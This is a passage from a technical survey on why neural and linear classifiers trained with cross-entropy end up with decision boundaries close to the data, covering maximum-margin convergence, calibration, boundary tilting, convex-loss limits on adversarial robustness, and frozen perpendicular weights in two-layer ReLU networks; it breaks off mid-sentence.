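Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training point a logit gap of at least 1, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. In the unequal-sampling case, ŵ puts the boundary in the middle, and the offset of ½ ln N is part of ρ(t).

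A point's pull on the boundary shrinks exponentially as its logit gap grows. Suppose two points have logit gaps of 2 and 3. The closer one pulls about 2.5 times as hard. If the weights grow fivefold, the gaps become 10 and 15, and the closer point pulls 148 times as hard. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary affect its direction, and their pull moves it away from them. The resulting boundary is the same one a hard-margin support vector machine finds by maximising the margin explicitly.

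The direction converges very slowly. Its error falls only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 therefore only about halves the error in direction.

The theorem also implies that cross-entropy training slowly corrects the slanted boundary from the start of the report, where the training points were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the logit was 3x₁ + 4x₂. Training never changes the coefficient of x₂, but it keeps increasing the coefficient of x₁, which turns the boundary towards the vertical even though the tilt can't be detected from the training points. If the first coefficient starts at 0 and the second at 4, the margin is 0.6 after about 22 units of time, 0.87 after 1,000 and 0.96 after a million.

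This result has several limits. One is that its margin is defined for boundaries through the origin. A bias b is treated as one more weight, on a constant input of 1, so minimizing the length of the weight vector also keeps b small. With single points at +1 and −4, the limit is w = b = 0.5, which puts the boundary at −1 instead of at the middle of the gap, −1.5. The margin is therefore 2, when 2.5 was possible. In some other linear problems, the margin is much worse.

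The choice of optimiser also affects the boundary. Soudry and colleagues multiplied one feature of a small dataset by 20 and trained with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes, Adam had separated the classes but had not reached the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent was approaching. For deep networks, their theorem applies only when a single layer is trained with the others held fixed, and only once the pattern of active ReLU units has stopped changing.

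### Other losses and finite training

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, asked which other losses lead to the same boundary. The answer depends on how fast the loss's slope shrinks as the logit gap becomes large. If the slope shrinks faster than any power of the gap, the weights tend to the maximum-margin direction, provided that the loss reaches zero and the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. If it shrinks only like a power of the gap, the weights generally do not tend to that direction. Hinge loss generally does not lead to the maximum-margin direction either, because training stops at a finite solution that depends on the starting weights.

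Replacing cross-entropy with another loss may not change the boundary. Focal loss, generalised cross-entropy, mean absolute error and squared error on probabilities also have exponential tails, so they lead to the same linear boundary when training succeeds under the stated conditions. Training may differ greatly before it reaches that boundary, and some of these losses may never separate the data because their gradients are very small on confident errors.

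With 1,000 points at +1 and one at −1, squared error on the logit gap converges exponentially fast to w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary in the middle without the long drift seen under cross-entropy. But squared error also penalises logit gaps above 1. With one positive point at +1, another at +5 and a negative point at −1, this penalty moves the boundary to 0.5 and halves the margin of the point at +1. Under cross-entropy, the distant point's influence eventually fades and the boundary returns to 0, so neither loss gives the wider margin on every dataset.

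Within this family, Nacson and colleagues found that exponential tails give the fastest convergence when the step size is fixed. They also showed that convergence is faster if the steps grow as the gradient shrinks, with the shortfall in the margin decreasing like log t/√t. Ignoring constants, that is 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t.

A classifier can have a decent margin on most points long before it reaches the widest possible margin. In *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, Shamir (2020) assumed inputs of length at most 1 and a dataset that some linear classifier separates with margin γ. With exponential loss and very small steps, after T units of time at least a fraction 1 − (γ²T)^(−α) of the points have a margin above (1 − α)γ/2, for any α between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1 and T is a million, setting α to 1/2 guarantees that at least 99% of the points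 have more than a quarter of the best margin. The guarantee does not cover the other 1%, which in a dataset of 1,001 points could include a lone point.

In the simplest linear case, cross-entropy favours wide margins. Points already classified correctly and with confidence pull only weakly on the boundary, so it moves slowly and the nearest points determine its direction. The first two steps of the sparse-data explanation (uneven pull and undetermined regions) can both hold while the boundary moves away from the data. Fragility needs a further cause, such as a poor starting point combined with too little training, very unequal sampling, or something in how deep networks learn.

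### When imbalance has a lasting effect

In the unequal-sampling case, the harm to the rare class fades with training because there is a gap between the classes. If the classes overlap, the boundary's shift towards the rare class is correct, and neither more training nor more data removes it. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, one centred at +1 and the other at −1, and the first is ten times as common. The true log-odds are 2x + ln 10, so the boundary with the fewest errors overall is at −1.15, beyond the centre of the rare class. It misclassifies 56% of the rare class and 1.6% of the common one.

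*On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses* (2020) makes the same point about logistic loss: imbalance pushes the boundary towards the minority class, and every training point influences where it ends up. In a support vector machine, points far from the boundary have no influence.

In high dimensions, a training set can be separable even when the classes overlap. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with the number of training points n and the number of dimensions d growing in proportion. They found that the training set is almost certainly separable when n/d is below a threshold, which depends on the class shares and the distance between the clouds. Having few points per dimension is therefore enough to make the weights grow without limit.

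Training to the maximum margin doesn't correct this imbalance. Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, with 15% of the points in the minority class, and compared the scores of training points with those of new points. Each class's scores on new points followed a bell curve. Scores on training points followed the same curve, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin was exactly on it. This was true of more than half of the minority class. The classifier had used the spare dimensions to push individual training points out to the margin, which doesn't move new points. Pushing out a few minority points takes less total adjustment than pushing out many majority points, so the maximum-margin solution puts the boundary closer to the minority class.

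Without a correction, the minority error rate approached 100% as the minority's share approached zero. The standard correction requires a margin τ times as large for the minority class. In this model, it shifts the boundary without rotating it. The best τ makes the two error rates equal and is roughly of order one over the square root of the minority's share. Therefore, even the boundary with the widest margin on the training set can lie close to a rare class because that class has too little data.

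### Why a boundary through a sparse region can be desirable

A boundary in a sparse region is not a defect in itself, because a small error in its position affects almost no inputs. In a denser region, with 40% of inputs per unit of length near the boundary, misplacing it by 0.1 units affects about 4% of inputs.

Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, relies on the cluster assumption that inputs in the same dense cluster probably belong to the same class. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that the boundary should therefore lie in a sparse region, because a boundary through a dense region would probably split a cluster between two classes. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) points out that unlabelled inputs help because they show where the sparse regions are. One common method penalises the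 network for changing its prediction when an unlabelled input changes slightly, which pushes the boundary out of the clusters.

*Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) cites a result by Rigollet that, under the cluster assumption, the error of a semi-supervised classifier decreases exponentially given enough unlabelled data. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* adds that the improvement appears in only part of the total error, so that part has to be examined separately. In practice, however, unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) reports that a support vector machine that uses unlabelled data to find sparse regions can do worse than one trained on the labelled data alone, partly because few labels are available for choosing how much weight to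 give the unlabelled data.

Robustness depends on where in the gap the boundary runs. Between points at −1 and +1, boundaries at 0 and −0.99 both lie in a sparse region, but their margins are 1 and 0.01. The assumption that boundaries lie in sparse regions therefore doesn't determine the position by itself. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* treats the widest-margin hyperplane as a direct way to implement the assumption, and that choice does determine the position. In thousands of dimensions, the assumption constrains the position even less, because nearly all the space around a typical image is empty.

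### Logit growth and calibration

The growing weights have a more immediate effect on confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size.

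Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were much worse calibrated than older, smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 4.9% for the small LeNet and 16.5% for a 110-layer network. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, as in the empty gap. In one training run, the loss on test images rose while the share misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

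Soudry and colleagues' theorem predicts this pattern. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation point wrong, the growing weights make it ever more confident in that mistake, and the validation loss grows at least like log t. They saw much the same in a CIFAR-10 network trained without any penalty on its weights:

| Passes through the data | Length of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
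| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number chosen on held-out data. It reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Rescaling all the logits by the same factor does not move the boundary, so a network's calibration is not evidence of how wide its margin is.

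Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) formalized this mechanism in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. In their model, the true labels follow a logistic rule with some randomness, but the training set is still separable because there are at least as many dimensions as training points. If gradient descent stops at the right moment, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If it runs indefinitely, the expected loss on new inputs becomes infinite and the calibration error never falls below a positive constant. The right moment depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

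They also found that, for some problems of this kind, every classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one, needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. This doesn't contradict Shamir's result, which requires the whole population to be separable. When labels are partly random, a classifier with a wide margin around every training point also has a wide margin around the points with wrong labels.

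More data reduces this overconfidence, so *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) trains classifiers on simulated examples and generates new ones throughout training. Architecture seems to matter too. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers were better calibrated than convolutional networks.

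Another approach is to stop the weights from growing. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removed the part of each training step that only scales the weights. Hedges proved that, for a class of networks that includes simple ReLU networks, a simplified version of the method stops where the loss can be reduced further only by raising confidence, not by improving the boundary. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and produced less overconfident predictions.

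Logit growth harms calibration only if accuracy fails to keep up, a condition that *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes explicit. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) show that the effect on calibration can be very different for training and test images. They proved that once a network classifies all its training images correctly, its calibration error on those images is within constant factors of the average of e^(−m), where m is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. Larger gaps therefore improve training calibration. With Muon, an optimiser that evens out the sizes of the gradient's components, the gaps became unusually large and the training calibration error fell almost to zero, but the network was badly overconfident on test images.

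Morosini and colleagues attributed this to logit gaps that are large at the training images and collapse nearby. They added two terms to the loss, one penalising changes in the prediction under attack and the other penalising a logit gap that changes quickly with the input. Together, the terms reduced test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019 for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with Muon. Used alone, the terms reduced it only to 0.052 and 0.046. The result fits their explanation, but calibration error tests it only indirectly, because confidence on test images can fall without the boundary moving away from them.

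## Proofs for linear classifiers

The boundary in the earlier example slanted along a direction in which the data did not vary at all. Tanay and Griffin extended this idea to directions in which the data vary a little, and called the mechanism boundary tilting.

### Boundary tilting

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of w·x + b, and its boundary is perpendicular to the weight vector w. Tilting the boundary means rotating w towards some direction z and adjusting b to match. If the data do not vary along z, every input keeps its label. Now suppose they follow a normal distribution with variance v along z and variance 1 along the direction that w starts from. Rotating w from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ then changes this share of the labels:

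(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

With v = 10⁻⁶, a rotation from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, so accuracy hardly changes. If the two class means differ only along the original direction, the distance from each mean to the boundary shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle. Here it falls to about a sixth of its original value, and so does the size of the perturbation an attacker needs to move a mean across the boundary.

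Tanay and Griffin measured fragility by the angle between w and the line that joins the two class means. At 0°, the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. Near 90°, the boundary almost touches both means. They proved that whenever the data have a direction of low enough variance, there is a tilted boundary that gives almost the same labels and has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a boundary.

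They then ran experiments with linear support vector machines. In their simplest problem, the left half of each image was noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier used only the right half, so fooling it meant turning that half grey, which a person would notice too. Then they replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. A classifier allowed to misclassify some training images stayed within 3° of the line between the means. One that had to fit every training image was 87° away, and barely visible changes fooled it.

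This second classifier has the maximum-margin boundary that cross-entropy training approaches on separable data. But to put the noise images on their assigned sides, it had to use directions in which the classes barely differ, and this brought the boundary close to nearly all the ordinary images. So when a few training points are very hard to separate, the maximum-margin theorem doesn't guarantee that the boundary will be far from most of the data.

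The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights, the angle grew from about 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest in between. The dangerous directions in these experiments were those with low but nonzero variance, which received the extra weight. Directions with zero variance received none of it, because a direction along which all the images have the same value can't help to fit any of them.

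Tanay and Griffin also used MNIST to test the claim that high dimension by itself makes linear classifiers fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker's effect on a logit grows with the number of pixels, but the logit itself grows too. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the attack still needed a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier wrong on 99% of test images.

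### Constant features and the bias

Nar and colleagues proved that cross-entropy training can itself tilt the boundary, even along directions in which the data do not vary. Suppose the training data are linearly separable and every point of both classes has the same coordinates Δ₁, Δ₂, … along some perpendicular directions r₁, r₂, …. An upright boundary would give these constant features no weight.

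The proof starts from the limit that Soudry and colleagues identified, the shortest vector (w, b) that gives every training point a logit gap of at least 1, with the bias b counting towards the length. This solution is a weighted sum of training points:

w = Σ αᵢxᵢ and b = Σ αᵢ

The coefficients αᵢ are positive or zero for one class and negative or zero for the other. Along r_k, each point i contributes αᵢΔ_k, so the weight on that constant feature is bΔ_k, which is nonzero unless the bias b or the constant Δ_k is zero.

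The rest of w has to separate the classes without help, since the constants cancel in any difference between two points. Its length is therefore at least 1/γ, where γ is the widest possible margin. By Pythagoras,

margin ≤ 1/√(1/γ² + b² · ΣΔ_k²)

A constant feature can act as a bias. If the boundary has to be far from the origin, the minimum-norm solution splits the offset between the bias and the constant features. Putting weight on those features tilts the boundary, while the bias would only shift it.

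Nar and colleagues inferred that the margin is likely to get worse as the data occupy fewer dimensions, since there are then more constant features and ΣΔ_k² can become much larger than 1/γ². A two-point example shows that this need not happen. Put one point of each class on an axis, at m + 1 and m − 1, and add constant features whose squares sum to S. The best margin is 1. The shortest solution has weight 1 on the axis and a bias of −m/(1 + S), so the margin is

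1/√(1 + m²S/(1 + S)²)

For m = 20:

| Sum of squared constants, S | Bias | Total weight on the constant features | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −19.8 | 1.98 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −0.198 | 1.98 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | −0.002 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

If every constant feature equals 1, S is the number of constant features. One such feature cuts the margin to a tenth of the optimum, a hundred reduce it less, and ten thousand barely reduce it. This happens because the bound contains b² as well as ΣΔ_k², and b shrinks as constant features take over its role. When there are many, each needs only a tiny weight, and the norm of their combined weight vector is also small.

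With S = 1, the points are (21, 1) and (19, 1), and the weight vector is (1, −10). The shortest path from (21, 1) to the boundary moves 0.01 along the axis that separates the classes and 0.099 along the constant feature. This perturbation is almost entirely off the data manifold, like the attacks described by the sparse-data explanation. More training would not remove the problem, because the boundary remains tilted in the limit of training.

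Yet the tilt is easy to avoid. Engineers routinely subtract the training mean from each feature, which turns every constant feature into 0 and removes the tilt. Constant features that are already 0, such as the corner pixels that are black in every MNIST digit, never cause it. Training the bias 100 times as fast as the weights would also nearly remove the tilt, since this is equivalent to giving the bias a constant input of 10 instead of 1. In the example with S = 1, the margin would then be 0.98.

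Other losses can have the same problem as cross-entropy. In the two-point example, squared error on the logit gap, trained from zero weights, ends at the same boundary, because the shortest weight vector that gives both points a logit gap of at least 1 gives both a gap of exactly 1. Nar and colleagues wrote that poor margins are not peculiar to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses would probably fail too. The poor margin in the theorem comes from data that lie away from the origin and a bias that is trained alongside other constant inputs.

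Nar and colleagues' remedy keeps the logarithmic loss but applies it to differences between points. With one point x and one point y from opposite classes, an ordinary training step adds a multiple of x to the weights and subtracts a multiple of y. The two multiples usually differ, so constant features don't cancel. The remedy is to train on x − y instead, for every pair of points from opposite classes, and choose the bias afterwards. Nar and colleagues proved that gradient descent then approaches the true maximum-margin direction, even when the data has constant features.

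Two attempts to extend the theorem are weaker. The first replaces constant features with directions along which every point of one class has a coordinate of at least Δ_k and every point of the other has at most Δ_k. The claimed bound, a margin of at most 1/√(b² · ΣΔ_k²), is false as stated. In the table's first row, the axis itself meets the condition with Δ = 20 and the bias is −20, so the margin should be at most 1/400, but it is 1. The proof squares the inequality w·r_k ≥ bΔ_k, a step that is valid only when the right-hand side is not negative.

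The second extension concerns deep networks. Nar and colleagues proved that if the layer that produces the final features is linear and its weights start at zero, all the training features are multiples of one vector. Such features lie on a line through the origin, so every perpendicular coordinate is 0 and the theorem's extra term disappears. This undermines their reading of the result as a sign that networks have poor margins in their last layer. Low-dimensional features worsen the margin through this term only if the flat set that contains them does not pass through the origin.

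### Low-variance directions and slow training

Nar and colleagues attributed fragile decision boundaries to the solution that training converges to, but Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, attributed them to training's failure to converge. In their example, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. To classify every case correctly, a classifier also has to use a feature that varies much less, such as whether the animal has a beak.

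In Haldar and colleagues' model, each input has a group of high-variance features and a group of low-variance ones. In the high-variance features, each class fills a hypercube evenly, with standard deviation σ∥ in each direction, and the two classes' hypercubes overlap. In the low-variance features, the standard deviation is a smaller σ⊥ and the hypercubes don't touch. A classifier can therefore separate the classes, but only by using the low-variance features. The researchers call the low-variance features "off-manifold", although the data do vary along them.

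The difficulty comes from the step size. For a linear classifier, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of p(1 − p) · xxᵀ, so the loss curves steeply along the weights of large features and gently along those of small ones. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step is too large for the steepest direction. The high-variance features therefore limit the step size to about 1/σ∥² for all the weights, including those that could safely take much larger steps.

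The gradient adds a second effect. Where the hypercubes overlap, points from opposite classes contribute gradients that move the high-variance weights in opposite directions and partly cancel. The more the classes overlap, the less there is to learn from those features.

Near the solution, each step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by roughly 1 − cσ²/σ∥², where σ is the standard deviation of its feature and c is a constant below 1. To bring the error below δ from a starting value E takes about

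log(E/δ) steps for a high-variance weight, and

(σ∥/σ⊥)² · log(E/δ) steps for a low-variance weight,

ignoring constants. A ratio of 100 between the standard deviations therefore means about 10,000 times as many steps. With c = 0.1, for instance, reducing the error tenfold takes 22 steps in a high-variance direction and 230,000 in a low-variance one.

Haldar and colleagues derived a similar split for the loss. A classifier that uses only the high-variance features can at best classify the points outside the overlap correctly and give each class probability 1/2 within it. If a fraction ν of the points lies in the overlap, its loss is about ν · ln 2. Training quickly reduces the loss to roughly that level, then slows by the factor (σ∥/σ⊥)². With ν = 0.01, the loss at that point is 0.007, which is low enough to look like convergence.

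A small calculation shows what happens to the margin in the meantime. Let class A consist of 99% common points at (100, 1) and 1% rare points at (−10, 1), and let class B be its mirror image, at (−100, −1) and (10, −1). The second feature separates the classes perfectly, and the maximum-margin boundary, x₂ = 0, is at distance 1 from every point. Starting from zero weights, and with no bias, gradient descent on cross-entropy gives approximately these values, where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

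| Training time | Average loss | Training accuracy | Rare points' distance to the boundary | Common points' distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.012 | 99% | wrong side | 100 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 100% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.88 | 2.2 |

The initial curvature rules out steps larger than about 0.0008, so one unit of time is well over a thousand steps. At time 120, the classifier gets every training point right and has a loss of 0.007, but it would misclassify the rare points after a change of 0.09. Only much longer training moves the boundary away from them.

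The last column is less favourable to the explanation. The rare points gain margin, but the common points lose almost all of theirs, which falls from 100 towards 1, because the classifier swaps a feature with a wide gap between the classes for one with a narrow gap. The fully trained classifier is better against an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5, but if the attacker can move them by 1.5, the maximum-margin boundary gets everything wrong while the classifier at time 1 still gets 99% right. Tanay and Griffin's noisy images have the same geometry, but their classifier became fragile by relying too much on low-variance directions, whereas Haldar and colleagues' relies on them too little. Both accounts can be right, since Tanay and Griffin's is about typical points and Haldar and colleagues' is about the hardest ones.

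The convergence theorem is also weaker than its wording suggests. Haldar and colleagues state their step counts as lower bounds, but they prove only that this many steps are enough; fewer might also work. They also confine the weights to a bounded region, without which separable data would have no finite best weights to converge to.

Using σ⊥ is also a problem because it measures only the spread within each class, while curvature depends on the average square of a feature, which includes the gap between the class means. In the calculation above, the second feature is exactly 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so σ⊥ is 0 and the formula predicts that training will never learn it. In fact, the classifier separates all the points after about 107 units of time. The proof treats the class means as constants, but their size relative to σ⊥ grows without limit as σ⊥ shrinks. Training is slow in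 directions where the data as a whole have a small scale, including the distance between the classes.

If slow convergence is the problem, an optimiser that adapts to curvature should help. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which in effect gives each direction its own step size and removes the factor (σ∥/σ⊥)². Haldar and colleagues recommend approximations to it for this reason. But some ways of speeding up the low-variance directions are unsafe. Tanay and Griffin used PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every principal direction, and then trained a support vector machine on the 3s and 7s. Its error rate on ordinary test images was only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels was enough to fool it, because whitening had magnified directions that contained only rounding error.

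Haldar and colleagues' account also suggests why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training inputs spreads them out in every direction, which matters most in directions where they had little spread. If σ∥ is 1 and σ⊥ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the slowdown drops from a factor of 10,000 to 100. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions.

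The two theorems differ on whether longer training corrects the tilt. If constant features cause it, more steps leave it in place, but centring the data removes it. If slow convergence causes it, more steps or a better optimiser should remove it, but centring doesn't. The harm isn't specific to the shape of cross-entropy in either case. Squared error has the same imbalance in curvature, since its Hessian is also an average of xxᵀ.

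### Convex losses and adversarial error

A third line of proof examines whether minimizing the training loss also makes a classifier robust. A prediction counts as an adversarial error if the input is misclassified or lies within a distance γ of the decision boundary. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) examines which training losses are calibrated for this error. A loss is calibrated if, at every input, pushing the expected loss close to its minimum also pushes the expected adversarial error close to its minimum. This property is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence.

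They proved that no convex loss has this property for linear classifiers, which rules out cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared error. The proof uses inputs for which both classes are equally likely. If φ(z) is the loss at logit gap z, the expected loss at such an input is ½(φ(z) + φ(−z)). When φ is convex, this expected loss is convex and symmetric around 0, so z = 0 is always a minimizer. An input with z = 0 lies on the decision boundary, so an attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct.

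The next table compares that position with z = 1 for an evenly split input, using γ = 0.5. Bao and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so z is also the distance to the boundary.

| | On the boundary, z = 0 | Away from it, z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error on the logit gap | 1 | 2 |
| 1 − p (mean absolute error) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
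| 1 − p, shifted by 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial error | 1 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy and squared error favour placing uncertain inputs on the boundary, where the adversarial error is worst. Hinge loss favours neither the boundary nor points away from it. The same is true of mean absolute error, which is not convex, because of the symmetry that makes it robust to wrong labels. Replacing z with z − 1 breaks this symmetry so that the loss favours keeping uncertain inputs away from the boundary, and Bao and colleagues proved that this shifted version is calibrated. They first claimed that minimising a calibrated loss guarantees the lowest possible adversarial error, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum because the guarantee needs further assumptions.

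The result depends heavily on ambiguous inputs. Bao and colleagues proved that hinge loss is calibrated if, for every input, one class is more likely than the other by some minimum amount. Cross-entropy is calibrated if the two class probabilities always differ by more than tanh(γ/2), because the logit gap that minimises cross-entropy is the true log-odds, which has to exceed γ. For γ = 0.1, the likelier class must always have a probability above about 52.5%. Most photographs in benchmark datasets are well above this threshold, so the theorem is weak evidence about why networks misclassify altered images of easily recognised cats.

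Bao and colleagues also compared losses on pairs of MNIST digits with γ = 0.1. For 0 against 1, the adversarial error was 1.7% with the shifted version of 1 − p, 8.7% with hinge loss and 32.1% with cross-entropy. For 0 against 5, the order was different, with errors of 34.0%, 23.3% and 26.9% respectively. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training, because it lets the weights grow. Under the theory's assumptions of weights of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1, a classifier trained with cross-entropy can never give a class more than 73% probability.

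Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a distance ε of each input. Other researchers have shown that no convex loss works for every distribution here either, when the classifier is not restricted to be linear. The standard counterexample spreads both classes evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A classifier that outputs a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where it outputs a tiny negative one, has nearly the lowest possible loss. But an attacker can reach both signs from every point and so cause an error every time, while always predicting the same class would be wrong only half the time.

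*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes such cases as rather atypical. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proved that when the data have a probability density, minimising the usual convex losses leads to the lowest adversarial error exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its error. For two normal distributions on a line with equal variance, it is unique in this sense whenever ε is less than half the distance between their means. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, minimising the worst-case cross-entropy also minimises the adversarial error, even without a density.

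## Proofs for networks with ReLU units

A network with ReLU units can bend its boundary around the data, so it can often keep a wide margin where a linear classifier cannot. Whether training finds such a boundary is a separate question. Most proofs about it treat networks with two layers and two classes:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

Each hidden unit i has a first-layer weight vector wᵢ and a single output weight uᵢ. Some versions add a bias inside the brackets. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class, and the absolute value of N(x) is the logit gap.

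### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues assumed that all the data lie in a linear subspace. The input has d dimensions, and ℓ of them are perpendicular to the subspace. The m first-layer weight vectors start with random normal entries of variance 1/d. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√m with random signs.

For a training example x with label y = ±1, the gradient of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

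L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · [1 if unit i is active, otherwise 0] · x

Everything before the final x is a single number, so each training step adds to wᵢ only multiples of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. It has no effect on the output for any input in the subspace, so it doesn't affect training or test accuracy.

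It does matter once an attacker moves the input out of the subspace. At an input with k active units, the perpendicular part of the output's gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over those units. Training never depended on the ŵᵢ, so this is still a sum of independent random vectors. Melamed and colleagues proved that its length is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If we treat the 216 directions that hold 95% of CIFAR-10's variance as the subspace, ℓ is 2,856 and d is 3,072. With half the units active, the bound is 0.48, and the typical length is about 0.68.

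A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, because units switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation z. It adds up the ŵᵢ of all units whose output weights oppose the prediction, subtracts those of the other units, and rescales the result. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each unit responds mainly to its own ŵᵢ. The opposing units become more active, the supporting ones don't, and the prediction flips. If k′ is the number of active opposing units, the length of z is at most

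8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

Apart from its sign, the direction of z is the same for every input.

The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d) so that the units don't interfere with each other. With ℓ = 2,856, this allows at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and opposing, the bound is about 47 times the logit gap, while a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of at most about 55. Melamed and colleagues describe the width condition as a technical limitation. Removing the proof's safety factor of 8√2 would reduce the bound to roughly four times the logit gap. At the scale of CIFAR-10, though, the theorem describes a mechanism but doesn't give a useful numerical bound.

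The gradient is a better measure of the mechanism's strength. A prediction with 99% confidence has a logit gap of 4.6, and at a slope of 0.68, removing that gap takes a change of about 6.8. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this would alter each pixel value by about 31 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is easy to see. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied, the changes that reached the boundary were not visually noticeable even in the 50th-closest direction. The effect of frozen weights of the standard size in a two-layer network is therefore much too weak to explain the fragility of real image classifiers, unless something else amplifies it.

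The argument hardly depends on the loss, which enters the gradient only through the number L′, so the same weights stay frozen under squared error and hinge loss. The loss does affect how large N(x) becomes, and cross-entropy has an advantage here because it keeps increasing the logit gap while the perpendicular slope stays fixed. Squared error on the logit gap stops at a gap of 1. By the same rough estimate, the distance is then 1.5, compared with 6.8 for cross-entropy.

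Starting with smaller weights helps because it shrinks the frozen part. If the initial standard deviation is β instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Setting β to 1/(d√2) brings this gradient below 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, has a similar effect. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The training data counteract this shrinkage only inside the subspace. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, reaching the same bound takes about 87,000 steps.

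Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks perpendicular to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks. It barely changed the distance for attacks within the subspace, as expected if those attacks have another cause.

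### Wide margins in the weights, narrow margins in the input

Fragile boundaries can also arise in directions that the data do explore. The reason is that "maximum margin" has a different meaning for ReLU networks than for linear classifiers. As Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains, once the loss is low enough, training with logistic loss drives the direction of the weights towards a solution of this problem:

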